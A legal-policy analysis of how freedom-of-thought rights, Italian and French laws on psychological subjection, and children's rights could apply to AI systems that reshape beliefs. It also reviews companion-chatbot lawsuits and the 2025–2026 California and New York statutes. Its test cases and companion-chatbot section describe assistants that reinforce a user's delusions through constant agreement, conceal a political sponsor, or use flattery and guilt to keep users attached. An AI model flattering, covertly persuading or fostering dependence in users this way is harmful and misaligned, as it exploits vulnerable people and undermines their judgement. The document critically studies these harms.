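Freedom of thought could be that right. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the United Nations to set out comprehensively what the right covers. Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to the General Assembly. The right appears in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. States may limit how people express their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety or the rights of others, but they may never interfere with thought itself, even in an emergency.

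Courts have seldom applied this strong protection. Shaheed notes that the UN's Human Rights Committee has, with one possible exception, decided complaints about freedom of thought under other rights, and that the European Court of Human Rights has also avoided engaging with it. The protection's strength may be part of the reason. If a right is absolute, a court that finds an interference can't consider whether it was justified. The court can then allow harmless advertising or a parent's nagging only by finding that they don't interfere with the right at all, which gives judges a reason to define the right narrowly or avoid using it.

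Besides coercion and manipulation, Shaheed describes a third way in which changing someone's thoughts might violate the right. He calls it modification, which alters the brain directly, for example through drugs or electrical stimulation, without free and informed consent. To identify manipulation, he suggests considering four factors, case by case:

- Consent: did the person agree to the practice, freely and with the relevant information?
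- Concealment: would a reasonable person have known about the intended influence?
- Unequal power: did the influencer use greater power to promote one account and exclude others, and could the person easily change or challenge this?
- Harm: did the influencer intend harm or cause it? Some scholars treat harm as making a violation worse rather than as a requirement.

Unequal power overlaps with the airmen's dependence, but concealment matters much more here than it did when Kokkinakis failed to introduce himself. The list also leaves out inducement, though an offer of money might affect whether someone consents freely.

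The right is also difficult to apply to AI systems that change what people want, because scholars disagree about what a thought is. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany limits the term to products of thinking with rich content, and excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. On that view, the right would cover the man's belief that his family is against him, but might not cover the feed user's new taste for angry clips. Others regard emotions as part of thinking, which would make the right broader and its absolute protection harder to apply.

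The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) is part of a security organisation whose members include European, Central Asian and North American states. Its policy brief *Think Again* (2025) applies these ideas to AI. It repeats Shaheed's four factors and agrees that nobody has a right to be immune from ordinary persuasion. It adds that inequality at work can matter, and that people may be unable to leave a platform without losing touch with groups that share information nowhere else. Users of recommenders can still decide whether to engage, but they have limited control over what they see and may not know that other people see something different.

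ODIHR also asserts that platforms make people susceptible to manipulation through subtle but systematic effects. Experiments on real feeds do not yet support a claim this strong, since they found small shifts or none. More practically, ODIHR's non-binding brief proposes that states require human rights assessments throughout an AI system's life, including before release. A developer could use such an assessment to look for dependence or concealment before anyone complains.

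In *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, which discusses political chatbots, Rinaldi (2026) argues that Article 9 has in practice protected settled religious and philosophical beliefs but left the process of forming beliefs mostly unprotected. Rinaldi wants courts to read it as covering that process, including how people form political judgements. Article 10, which protects the freedom to hold opinions as well as to express them, would cover the stage between private deliberation and public speech. Judges could then use both articles to review what companies do and how states respond.

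This proposal would fill the gap left by the two Greek cases. Part of its factual basis is less secure. Rinaldi expects chatbots to influence people cumulatively, but the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant found almost no effect on political views. The proposal would also need a test for damage to the process, or every campaign conversation would be open to challenge. That test could partly consider how dependent the person is and how hard it is for them to leave.

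### Speech that users want to hear

Any such protection can conflict with free speech, particularly in the United States, where the First Amendment restricts what the government may do to speakers. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) doubts that chatbots have speech rights of their own, since they probably lack interests for such rights to protect, but argues that users and developers have better claims.

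Users may have a right to receive information even if its source has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the US Supreme Court acknowledged that the government's refusal of a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to speak, affected the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein infers that the government must justify restrictions on what a chatbot may tell people who want to listen. Marco Bassini reaches a similar conclusion for Europe, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects receiving ideas as well as sharing them.

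Developers may have rights because they choose what their systems output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. It left open whether the same is true of recommendation algorithms. Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech.

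Some scholars object that a recommender only predicts what people will watch and so expresses nothing. Brown replies that a newspaper editor who decided to print whatever readers found engaging would be making an expressive choice. The comparison is reasonable, but the editor would know what was in the paper, whereas nobody at the company in the feed case chose to tell this woman anything about politics. A rule that denied the system credit for changing her tastes would still let the company recommend any clip, and even favour political clips openly. But a US court that accepted Brown's comparison might treat the choice of training objective as protected, so a regulator could not assume that the rule would be upheld.

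The right to receive information can also support regulation. Brown discusses an argument by the philosopher Marciel that citizens have this right because they need to be well informed, which could require governments not to interfere, or to do more, for example by making providers present several sides of a controversial question. A law that made the sponsor of a political chatbot identify itself would not reduce what voters can hear, but it would still need safeguards. Chomanski and Lauwaert, two critics of compulsory labels on AI-generated political content, warn that governments would look harder for violations in messages they disliked. The Greek police had enforced a law in a similar way, even though it formally protected every known religion.

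### Unaccountable power over the mind

These tests all apply to a particular influence. The republican tradition in political philosophy instead holds that it is wrong to have the power to influence people without answering to them. On this view, a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one party can interfere in another's choices "with impunity and at will". Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea of liberty to algorithms.

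Hamilton argues that social media companies dominate their users because executives can change what people see and think without having to consider their interests. He acknowledges research that casts doubt on whether the companies' algorithms radicalise people, but his argument doesn't depend on whether they do. Even a feed that has never changed anyone's mind would be objectionable if its owner could use it to do so and nobody could hold the owner to account. On his view, an investigator would not have to work out what the woman in the feed case would have wanted without the feed.

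Hamilton answers two objections. The first is that newspapers and television have similar power, and he accepts that the same criticism may apply to them. The second is that users can delete their accounts. He replies that avoiding these systems altogether would mean giving up much of the internet, including for work, and that anyone who managed it would still live under politicians elected by people whose feeds had influenced them.

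Hamilton's remedies give users and the public some power in return. Companies could explain each recommendation and make it easier to override. Representatives of the public could regulate the algorithms, through international bodies where necessary, and people could contest what the algorithms do. Hamilton credits platforms for "Not interested" buttons, but the public institutions matter more, because a company that can remove or ignore such a button whenever it likes still has most of its power.

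This account resembles the court's treatment of the airmen, since the officers' rank made their conversations suspect even without threats. But the court looked at how the airmen had experienced these particular conversations, and it did not condemn all discussion between ranks. The republican account is less useful for judging single cases. An unaccountable company that leads a listener to Bach has the same power as one that leads her to angry politics. The account explains why a regulator should be able to inspect and correct a dominant feed, but not which changes the regulator should correct.

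### What the factors say about the three cases

In the feed case, the factors from the Greek judgments count only weakly against the company. The woman has no superior who will notice if she stops watching. The company doesn't reward her for adopting a political view, and nothing suggests that she was in distress. She may lose touch with friends if she leaves the platform, but she can skip a clip without offending anyone. Unlike Antoniadis, who knew that his officers wanted to convert him but felt unable to walk away, she may not know that the feed is steering her. Shaheed's factors fit her situation better because they concern whether she knew about an influence and could change it. The republican objection is stronger still if the platform is dominant, though it would apply equally if she had gone on watching cooking videos.

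The man in the assistant case resembles Mrs Zounara. He is troubled, he began the conversations, and he could close the app. On the court's reasoning, his distress would count only if his condition called for special protection or the assistant put improper pressure on him. His growing belief that his family is plotting against him may well be a sign of such a condition. The assistant's developer can look for such signs in conversations and, before release, could test how the assistant responds to simulated users who show them. The assistant's agreement with him isn't an inducement in the court's sense, because the assistant doesn't offer it in return for a change of belief. As he trusts his relatives less, he may come to depend on the assistant, which would make it harder for him to stop using it.

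The factors would apply much more clearly to an assistant that people have to use. Suppose an employer requires its staff to use a chatbot that keeps raising the company's political views. An employee who expects her manager to read the transcripts is in much the same position as the airmen, even if the chatbot is polite and nobody intended to pressure her.

The voter in the campaign case spends ten minutes with the chatbot, about as long as Mrs Kyriakaki spent with her visitors. She can leave whenever she likes, and the sponsor has no authority over her and offers her nothing. The chatbot may have far more information about policy than she does, but Kokkinakis also knew far more doctrine than his listener. Both speakers also concealed whom they represented. Under the court's approach, the state could hardly punish the sponsor for improper persuasion on these facts.

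The concealment would count against the sponsor under both Shaheed's factors and the dissenting judges' idea that honest teaching has to be open. The majority's judgment doesn't prevent a state from addressing it with a milder measure. The judgment required any restriction to be proportionate, and Kokkinakis had received a prison sentence for a conversation. A duty to name the sponsor at the start would be a much lighter burden. Unlike Mrs Kyriakaki, the voter could then decide whether to have the conversation at all.

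## Italian and French laws on psychological subjection

The European Court of Human Rights counted brainwashing among the improper ways to convert people, but did not say how a judge would recognise it. From 1930, Italy's penal code included a similar crime, which it called *plagio*. Article 603 set a prison term of 5 to 15 years for anyone who subjected a person to his own power so as to reduce that person to "a total state of subjection".

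### Article 603 and the Braibanti trial

In Roman law, *plagium* meant seizing a free person or someone else's slave. The Italian Constitutional Court's *Sentenza 96/1981* (1981) recounts how the drafters of the 1930 code moved enslavement into its own article and kept the old name for a new, partly mental offence. Most members of the parliamentary commission objected that the offence was too vague, but the justice minister overruled them. In his view, the victim's consent was no defence, and someone could be a victim while still free to travel and write letters.

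In more than 50 years, only one person was convicted under the article. In July 1968 a Rome court found Aldo Braibanti, a writer and former anti-fascist partisan, guilty of subjugating two young men who had lived with him. The family of one of them, Giovanni Sanfratello, had put him in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors gave him electroshock treatment. Sanfratello told the court that he had lived with Braibanti by choice. The court sentenced Braibanti to nine years in prison, which the appeal court reduced. Many Italians believed he was really convicted for being homosexual.

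The trial court held that *plagio* required only psychological domination, not physical control. The appeal court described the victim as an "automaton" who had lost his critical faculties and replaced his own ideals with another man's. Sanfratello's denial could therefore hardly help Braibanti, since a person dominated in this way would presumably deny it too. The Greek airman Kafkas was in a milder version of Sanfratello's position, since the courts in his case didn't believe that he had converted freely.

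### Why the Constitutional Court struck the crime down

In 1978 a judge investigating a Catholic priest, Emilio Grasso, for *plagio* asked the Constitutional Court to review Article 603. The Italian constitution allows punishment only under a law, and the court had long read this as requiring precise definitions of crimes. It now held that a criminal law must also describe something that judges can verify with current knowledge. A law against bewitching one's neighbour, for example, could be clearly worded, but every conviction under it would be arbitrary.

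The court then reasoned that anyone who accepts another person's ideas gives up a little independence, and that the resulting dependence can be strong and long-lasting in ordinary relationships. Its examples were lovers, priests and believers, teachers and pupils, and doctors and patients. Dependence alone therefore can't be a sign of crime.

A prosecutor could reply that the crime lies in how the dependence came about. Persuasion leaves the listener able to criticise and refuse, while suggestion works directly and irresistibly. The court thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to separate the two in practice, because of what a judge would have to establish:

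- Intensity: everyone is suggestible to some degree, and nobody can measure the point at which another person's influence prevents the free use of one's will.
- Prior inclination: the supposed victim may already have been disposed to accept what he heard.
- Results: all that remains is how he behaved afterwards, and a judge will tend to find suggestion where that behaviour departs from social norms.

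Any love affair, religious commitment or political allegiance could therefore become criminal if it was devoted enough and society considered it deviant. The Braibanti trial is a fairly good example.

The court added that nobody had shown that one person could completely enslave another by psychological means alone. Judges had got round this by requiring only an "almost" total loss of freedom, which the court thought changed the crime parliament had defined. It agreed with critics who had compared Article 603 to a drifting mine.

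Lawyers for two civil claimants against Grasso had proposed a narrower reading of Article 603, which would have required proof that the accused had cut the victim off from other people and that the victim felt bereft once the relationship ended. The government's lawyers similarly argued that the freedom to form one's thoughts comes before the freedom to express them, so nobody has a right to speech whose only purpose is to keep a listener away from every other source. The court answered that nothing in the article supported the narrower reading, that missing someone is a matter of degree, and that isolation means little on its own. It left the free-speech question open.

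This is the least convincing part of the judgment. Courts routinely decide whether a man stopped his wife from seeing her friends, and they could decide whether a preacher did the same to a follower. The court had good reason not to rewrite the statute, but parliament could have written a new one based on isolation.

Much of the English commentary on *plagio* comes from critics of anti-cult laws. CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions whose founder has long opposed theories of brainwashing, hosts an English translation of the Italian Constitutional Court's judgment. The translation renders the court's psychological "dependence" as "psychic addiction", which makes love and religion sound like illnesses. The court found that total subjection was unproven and that no one had a reliable way to tell when lesser influence became criminal. A reader who relied on the critics' commentary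 might wrongly conclude that the court had dismissed mental domination as a myth.

### France punishes the abuse, then the subjection

French critics of cults wanted the opposite of what Italy had done. *Panorama des décisions rendues en matière d'abus de faiblesse* (2015), the anti-cult association UNADFI's survey of court decisions, criticizes older French law for covering the thefts and assaults but not the corrupted relationship of power behind them.

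France's parliament considered creating an offence of "mental manipulation" while debating what became the About-Picard law of 2001. It could not define one without restricting personal freedom too much, according to the *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2023) of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on its bills. The law therefore punished abusing a person's weakness rather than creating it. The offender had to fraudulently abuse that weakness to lead the victim into an act or omission that seriously harmed them. The law protected minors, people weakened by age, illness, disability or pregnancy, and anyone in a state of "psychological or physical subjection" that resulted from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of impairing judgement.

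The best-known offender is Thierry Tilly. Over several years, he convinced eleven members of an aristocratic family that enemies were plotting against them. They shut themselves away in their country house in Monflanquin, broke with friends and relatives, and lost about 4.5 million euros. In 2013 an appeal court in Bordeaux sentenced him to ten years for this and related offences.

France recorded 878 cases of abuse of people in subjection from 2016 to 2022, with 1,065 victims, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Only 49 of these cases involved a cult leader. The figures don't show how many cases led to convictions. In 2016 France's highest criminal court held that the French law's wording was clear enough for judges to apply without risk of arbitrariness. The Italian court had reached the opposite conclusion about Article 603.

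In 2024 parliament went further and made subjection itself an offence. The *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024) makes it a crime to place or keep someone in this state if doing so seriously damages their health or leads them to a seriously harmful act or omission. According to the Assemblée's report, some victims suffer from the subjection itself, for example by losing contact with their families, and courts had not always treated this as a harmful act under the 2001 law.

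| | Italy, 1930 | France, 2001 | France, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Any | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques capable of impairing judgement | The same |
| Victim's state | Total subjection | Subjection | Subjection |
| Fraudulent abuse of that state | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Further harm | Not required | The abuse must be meant to lead to a seriously harmful act or omission | Serious damage to health, or a seriously harmful act or omission |
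| Prison term | 5 to 15 years | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years, or 5 if committed online |

The law committee of the Sénat, France's upper house, deleted the new offence from the bill, warning that it would reach every kind of hold over a person, whether religious, ideological, marital or within a family. The Italian court's list was roughly the same, but also included teachers and doctors. The Assemblée restored the offence, arguing that its terms were clear and that criminal offences often overlap. The offence covers only conduct since May 2024, so judges have had little time to work out its limits.

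### Does the French wording meet the Italian objection?

The French law clearly meets part of the Italian court's objection. French prosecutors don't have to prove total subjection, which the Italian court thought impossible. They can prove pressure with evidence such as threatening messages or several witnesses who heard the same demand. They can also prove harm, since a doctor can testify that a patient stopped eating and a bank can show where the victim's savings went.

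The French law's reference to "techniques" is weaker. Its verb, *altérer*, usually means to change for the worse, so a sound argument that changes someone's mind would not count. But a judge then has to know what the victim's unimpaired judgement would have been like, and the law lists no techniques and gives no test for recognising one. The Italian law had the same problem, because it required separating persuasion from suggestion.

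Harm is also not enough to condemn the influence that led to it. If a woman gives her savings to a monastery and takes a vow of poverty, her children may consider this seriously harmful, while she may consider it the best decision of her life. A court that sides with the children because it finds monasteries odd is judging the influence by its results, which is what worried the Italian court.

The Assemblée's report reprints a checklist that makes this more likely. The psychiatrist Philippe-Jean Parquet proposed nine signs of a mental hold and considers five enough. They include a forced break with earlier values and habits, allegiance to a person or group, growing openness to their ideas, putting one's life at another's disposal, and being unmoved by outside opinion. A sincere novice in a convent might show five. The signs are not part of the statute, and nearly all describe the follower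 rather than what the leader did.

On balance, the 2001 law answers the Italian objection better than the 2024 law does. It requires the judge to find a further act, fraudulent abuse, such as Tilly's taking the family's money. The 2024 offence has no such requirement, so more depends on "techniques". It is least open to the objection when the prosecutor relies on pressure, and most open to it when the only evidence of a technique is that the victim changed.

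### A right to mental integrity

The German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel propose a different test in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). They point out that criminal law protects the body, including the brain, much more thoroughly than the mind, and outline an offence of severe interference with another person's mind. Their test depends mainly on whether the influence bypasses the person's control over her own thinking. A drug slipped into a drink does, but words and pictures usually don't, because the person perceives them and can consider or reject them.

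This approach works well for drugs and brain stimulation, where it is easy to see how the influence reaches a person. It is less helpful for AI systems, which mostly work through words and pictures. A user understands an assistant's flattery in the ordinary way, but he may have little control over how much he enjoys it. To conclude that the flattery bypasses his control, a judge would again need the criterion that the Italian court could not find.

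Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity, but its more detailed rules concern medicine and biology, such as consent to treatment. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it doesn't directly bind companies. It could help judges interpret a statute on manipulation, though it doesn't define when an influence damages someone's integrity rather than just changing their mind.

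### The test cases in Italy and France

Article 603 would cover none of the three test cases, because nobody in them is in total subjection. It is less clear whether the French offences would cover any of them.

In the feed case, a prosecutor would first have to show that the company aimed its influence at a particular person. The Conseil d'État accepted the new offence on the understanding that it covers actions directed at an identified person, not general statements on a social network. The bill included the word "direct" to make this clear, but the final text does not. The people who made the angry clips were addressing everyone, but the feed picked those clips for this woman's account, so its operator might not escape on this ground. The prosecution would still fail, because recommending a clip is hardly pressure, nothing suggests that anyone controls her judgement, and a new taste for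 politics is not serious damage to her health.

The assistant case is closer. As in the Tilly affair, someone comes to believe in a plot and trusts his relatives less. The 2024 offence covers keeping a person in subjection as well as placing him in it, so it may not matter that the man's suspicion came first. If he becomes seriously ill or breaks with his whole family, a court could find the necessary harm. His high ratings would not settle the matter either. The Assemblée's report compares protecting people from a hold they have accepted to making them wear seat belts, and expresses doubt that anyone freely consents when a technique has impaired his judgement.

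But Tilly invented a plot and the family lost its fortune, while the assistant agreed with a suspicion the man already had. To convict, a court would have to treat weeks of agreement as a technique capable of impairing judgement. French law allows companies to be prosecuted for this offence, but it generally requires intent for crimes this serious, and a developer who trained an assistant on users' approval didn't mean to subjugate anyone. Internal warnings that the company ignored would strengthen the case, but they would show that it knew some users would come to harm, not that it intended to keep this man in subjection.

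The campaign case meets none of the requirements for these offences. Ten minutes of mostly accurate argument is not serious or repeated pressure, the voter is not in subjection, and changing one's vote is not a serious harm to oneself. Neither country's offence depends on whether the sponsor gave its name.

### Is an AI system's influence easier to prove?

The Italian court's objection was partly about evidence. It said that nobody knew how one person could subjugate another, how long the effect lasted or how to measure it. No one could observe how Sanfratello's life would have gone without Braibanti. With an AI system, however, a developer can give different versions to different groups of users and compare what happens to them.

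This largely solves two of the court's problems, at least for groups. The difference between the groups measures how strong the influence was. Prior inclination is no longer an excuse, because random assignment puts about as many already inclined people in each group. The large British experiments on political persuasion measured chatbots' influence this way, to within a fraction of a point for some features.

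The line between persuasion and suggestion is harder to test, but researchers can study it by changing what the system says, for instance by adding irrelevant claims to a political chatbot's case. If an assistant's agreement strengthens a belief equally whether the evidence for it is good or bad, the user is not responding to evidence. Such results would be better evidence for a court than its own opinion of the beliefs that people ended up with. The court would still have to decide how much of this influence the law should allow, since people also trust their friends for reasons other than the quality of their arguments.

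A criminal court must also decide what harmed a particular person. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 users of an ordinary assistant develop a serious delusion within a year, and that 3 in every 1,000 users of a more agreeable version do. If the extra agreement never prevents a delusion, the chance that it caused any one delusion in the second group is about one in three, which is much too low to convict anybody. Yet if 100 million people used the agreeable version, there would be 100,000 additional delusions a year, and a regulator could act on that figure without knowing which users were harmed.

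Chat logs can improve the estimate for one man. They would show whether he or the assistant first mentioned a plot, whether he ever tried to drop the idea, and how the assistant replied if he did. The witnesses against Braibanti had to reconstruct years of private conversation from memory. A log still leaves out the rest of the man's life, including whether his family really had turned against him.

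The company also controls most of this evidence. It holds the logs, and it may have replaced the version of the assistant that the man used. If it has, outside experts can't test how that version responds to a frightened user. Researchers can't ethically try to make people deluded, so they have to work with simulated users or study milder effects, such as how willing someone is to apologise after a quarrel. A legal duty to keep old versions and their test results would help courts and regulators. The 2024 French law already lets prosecutors and courts ask listed state services for expert information about subjection, provided those services don't comment on the accused's conduct. A similar arrangement could give prosecutors and courts access to people who know how to test an AI system.

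## Children's right to development and companion chatbots

French prosecutors don't have to prove psychological subjection when the victim of an abuse of weakness is a minor, because the law assumes that children need protection. Deciding which preferences to respect is the recurring difficulty in protecting adults. The law on children largely avoids this difficulty by protecting the process through which a child becomes able to decide for herself.

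### The German order on school closures

In April 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany's parliament ordered schools to close in any district where new infections exceeded 165 per 100,000 residents in a week. Where the rate exceeded 100, pupils had to alternate between classroom and home. Several pupils and their parents complained that this violated their constitutional rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021) rejected their complaints but recognised a right to school education. In an earlier case, the court had left open whether such a right existed.

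The court began with Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, which is also one source of the general right of personality. Children hold this right themselves, but they need help to become what the court calls "self-reliant persons within society". That is mainly their parents' job. The state must make sure that it happens, though, and sometimes has to add to what parents do. Its responsibility covers every part of a child's life that is essential to the development of personality, and the court cited an earlier decision about publications that harm minors. Article 7(1), which puts schools under state supervision, extends the duty to education. The resulting right has three parts:

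- **Minimum standards.** The state must provide the schooling that children need to become self-reliant. It doesn't have to do more than is realistically possible, and pupils can't demand a particular kind of school, but a shortage of money doesn't excuse the state from the minimum.
- **Equal access.** The state may not be arbitrary or discriminatory in deciding who can attend the programmes it offers.
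- **Defence against interference.** Pupils can challenge a measure that takes away teaching their school normally offers, unless the state is reforming the school system itself.

The complaint relied on the defence against interference, and the court agreed that the interference was serious. According to the head of a teachers' association, each pupil had lost between 350 and 800 hours of lessons since March 2020, or about half a school year on average. Experts told the court that children also learn social skills at school by dealing with one another. The court concluded that digital spaces can't adequately replace physical ones for this purpose.

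The pupils still lost, because the closures protected life and health while infections were rising exponentially. The court could not establish that testing pupils twice a week would have worked as well as closing schools. The closures applied only in badly affected districts and expired after about two months, and the German states could exempt final-year classes. The states also had to provide distance learning wherever possible, and pupils whose schools offered hardly any could demand it.

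A child could not use this order to sue a chatbot company, because the right binds the state. But the order gives a parliament good reason to regulate products that hinder children's development. Such regulation could also follow the court's approach to evidence, which allows parliament to restrict rights on uncertain evidence when the danger is grave. The longer a restriction lasts, the better the evidence for it must be, and the state has to help gather that evidence.

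### The UN Convention and its guidance on digital life

The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds almost every country, but the United States has not ratified it. Article 6 requires states to ensure children's survival and development as far as possible. Under Article 29, education must aim to develop a child's personality, talents and abilities fully and to prepare her for responsible life in a free society.

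The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how states should apply the Convention online. It isn't binding, though the German court cited it in support of distance learning. The committee wants states to prohibit companies from profiling or targeting children of any age for commercial purposes, including based on traits a company has only inferred. Recommenders should not put paid commercial or political content ahead of children's own choices. States should also ensure that automated filtering and profiling do not manipulate or interfere with children's ability to form opinions, and that companies do not use highly persuasive or gambling-like design to put profit before a child's interests.

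In one overly broad passage, the committee tells states to ensure that automated systems are not used "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". An automated mathematics tutor influences both when it encourages a discouraged pupil to try again. The committee probably meant manipulation and software that infers emotions, which the surrounding sentences discuss, but a developer could not comply with the wording as it stands.

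The committee considers children's rights to information, privacy and political expression as well as their protection. States must also respect children's "evolving capacities", meaning that children gradually gain competence and independence. One child told the committee that digital technology had introduced them to major aspects of their identity. Keeping children offline can therefore also hinder their development.

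### A goal in place of a preference

A 14-year-old's preferences are less settled than an adult's, and parents, teachers and friends are bound to shape them. Neither what she wanted at 12 nor what she will want at 16 is an obvious standard for judging a product she uses at 14. The law instead sets the goal that she should become able to run her own life among other people. That goal doesn't specify her tastes, since a self-reliant adult may prefer cooking videos or angry politics.

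An investigator then has to find out whether, after some months with an AI system, a child is more or less able to reason, make choices and get on with people when she isn't using it. Researchers could study this without knowing her "true" preferences, by looking at whether she still sees her friends, whether she can stop using the system when she means to, and whether she checks what it tells her.

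However, the goal is loosely defined. The German court left the states to decide what kind of school serves it best, and people will also disagree about chatbots. A shy boy who practises conversation with a chatbot may be gaining confidence or avoiding his classmates. Someone could check by seeing whether he talks to them more a few months later.

Children's law also differs from the law on adults in that it can require others to help. A right to privacy mostly protects a person from interference, whereas a pupil whose school closed could demand lessons.

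### How companion chatbots sustain attachment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that only handle customer service or only discuss a video game.

Several features of companion chatbots can work together to keep users attached. The chatbot plays a character with a name and apparent feelings, praises users and seldom disagrees with them. It remembers what they tell it, so each conversation continues the last, and switching products would mean losing that history. Users who have been away get a notification inviting them back, and if they try to leave, the character may say that it will miss them. Some products could also charge users to continue the relationship. Teenagers learn from coping with friends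 who have their own needs, get bored and sometimes object, and they may get less of this practice from a chatbot that is available all night and asks for little except more conversation.

Recent statutes ban most of these features for children, which shows what legislators feared but not how common the features are. But AI companions are widely used. Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) repeats figures that 72 percent of teenagers have used one and half use them regularly.

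### Garcia v. Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that the company or other users created. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on the chatbots, that one of them had kept up a romantic and sexual relationship with him, and that the company had designed its product in a way that made this foreseeable.

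The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish any of them.

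In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle the case, along with those of several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death or whether the First Amendment would ultimately have protected the company. The ruling still matters to later plaintiffs because it let a claim about a chatbot's design get past the first stage. A claim about design also fits the evidence better than a claim about any single message, since attachment builds up over months.

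In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. This was a product decision, not an admission of fault. On 12 October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says it will transfer user data to the buyer, except the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who confided in its characters have less protection, and few can have expected their confidences to be included in a bankruptcy sale.

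The claims in other cases are still allegations. Kentucky's attorney general has brought the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

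### What the new laws forbid

California's SB 243 was the first of the laws compared here. It requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images and suggestions, and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

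These duties are modest. An earlier draft, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) analysis, would have required reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", but the enacted law has no such clause. CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also did not sign a stricter bill that child advocates preferred. The stricter bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

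California went much further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The enacted text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, including severe psychological harm, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also submit to independent audits.

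New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, instead lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, so it reaches general assistants as well as companions. These are the main rules for minors:

| | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
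| Main duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Praise | No rule | No excessive praise or flattery | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Relationship | Must disclose that it is AI | No romance, claimed emotions or claimed special understanding | No claimed emotions, and no personal, professional or authority role |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default | No personal details from earlier sessions or from over 12 hours ago |
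| Time | Reminder every 3 hours | By default, 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day | No limit |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |

Both 2026 laws also prohibit a chatbot from encouraging a child to hide its use or to avoid getting help from suitable adults. (California asks for "reasonable measures" to prevent such behaviour, while New York bans the features outright.)

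New York's list has a clear aim but also covers some helpful behaviour. A chatbot that tutors a child in algebra arguably takes on a professional role, and one that says it prefers the second draft of her essay may be offering a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, an analyst quoted by Levy, says the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The memory rule also has a drawback. If a girl mentions on Monday that classmates are bullying her, the chatbot is not allowed to use this on Thursday, when she sounds worse. California's rule seems better because it exempts information necessary for the child's safety.

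Several other laws are narrower. SB 243 resembles a New York law on AI companions that was already in force. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that Illinois has banned AI systems from communicating with clients in therapy, and that Maine and Utah have acted against chatbots that pass for human.

### How good is the evidence?

Legislators had evidence of tragic individual cases and high rates of use, but neither shows how companion chatbots affect teenagers in general. As with adults' delusions, a teenager's distress may have begun before they used the chatbot, and the lawsuits that might have tested this have so far produced mostly allegations and a settlement. Surveys of use can't show whether chatbots comfort lonely children or make them lonelier.

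The closest evidence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where agreeable assistants made adults less willing to mend a quarrel. One could reasonably worry that this would matter more to a 14-year-old, who is still learning how to make up with friends, but the experiments didn't test that. The German court's experts support the worry only indirectly in their comments on social skills, because children lost their classmates' company during the school closures, while a child with a chatbot may keep it.

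A better study would recruit teenagers who already use companions and randomly assign some of them to a version with memory, notifications and flattery turned off. After a few months, researchers could compare how much time the two groups spend with friends and how they handle disagreements. This design would be easier to justify than giving companions to children who don't use them. It would also test the features that the new laws restrict.

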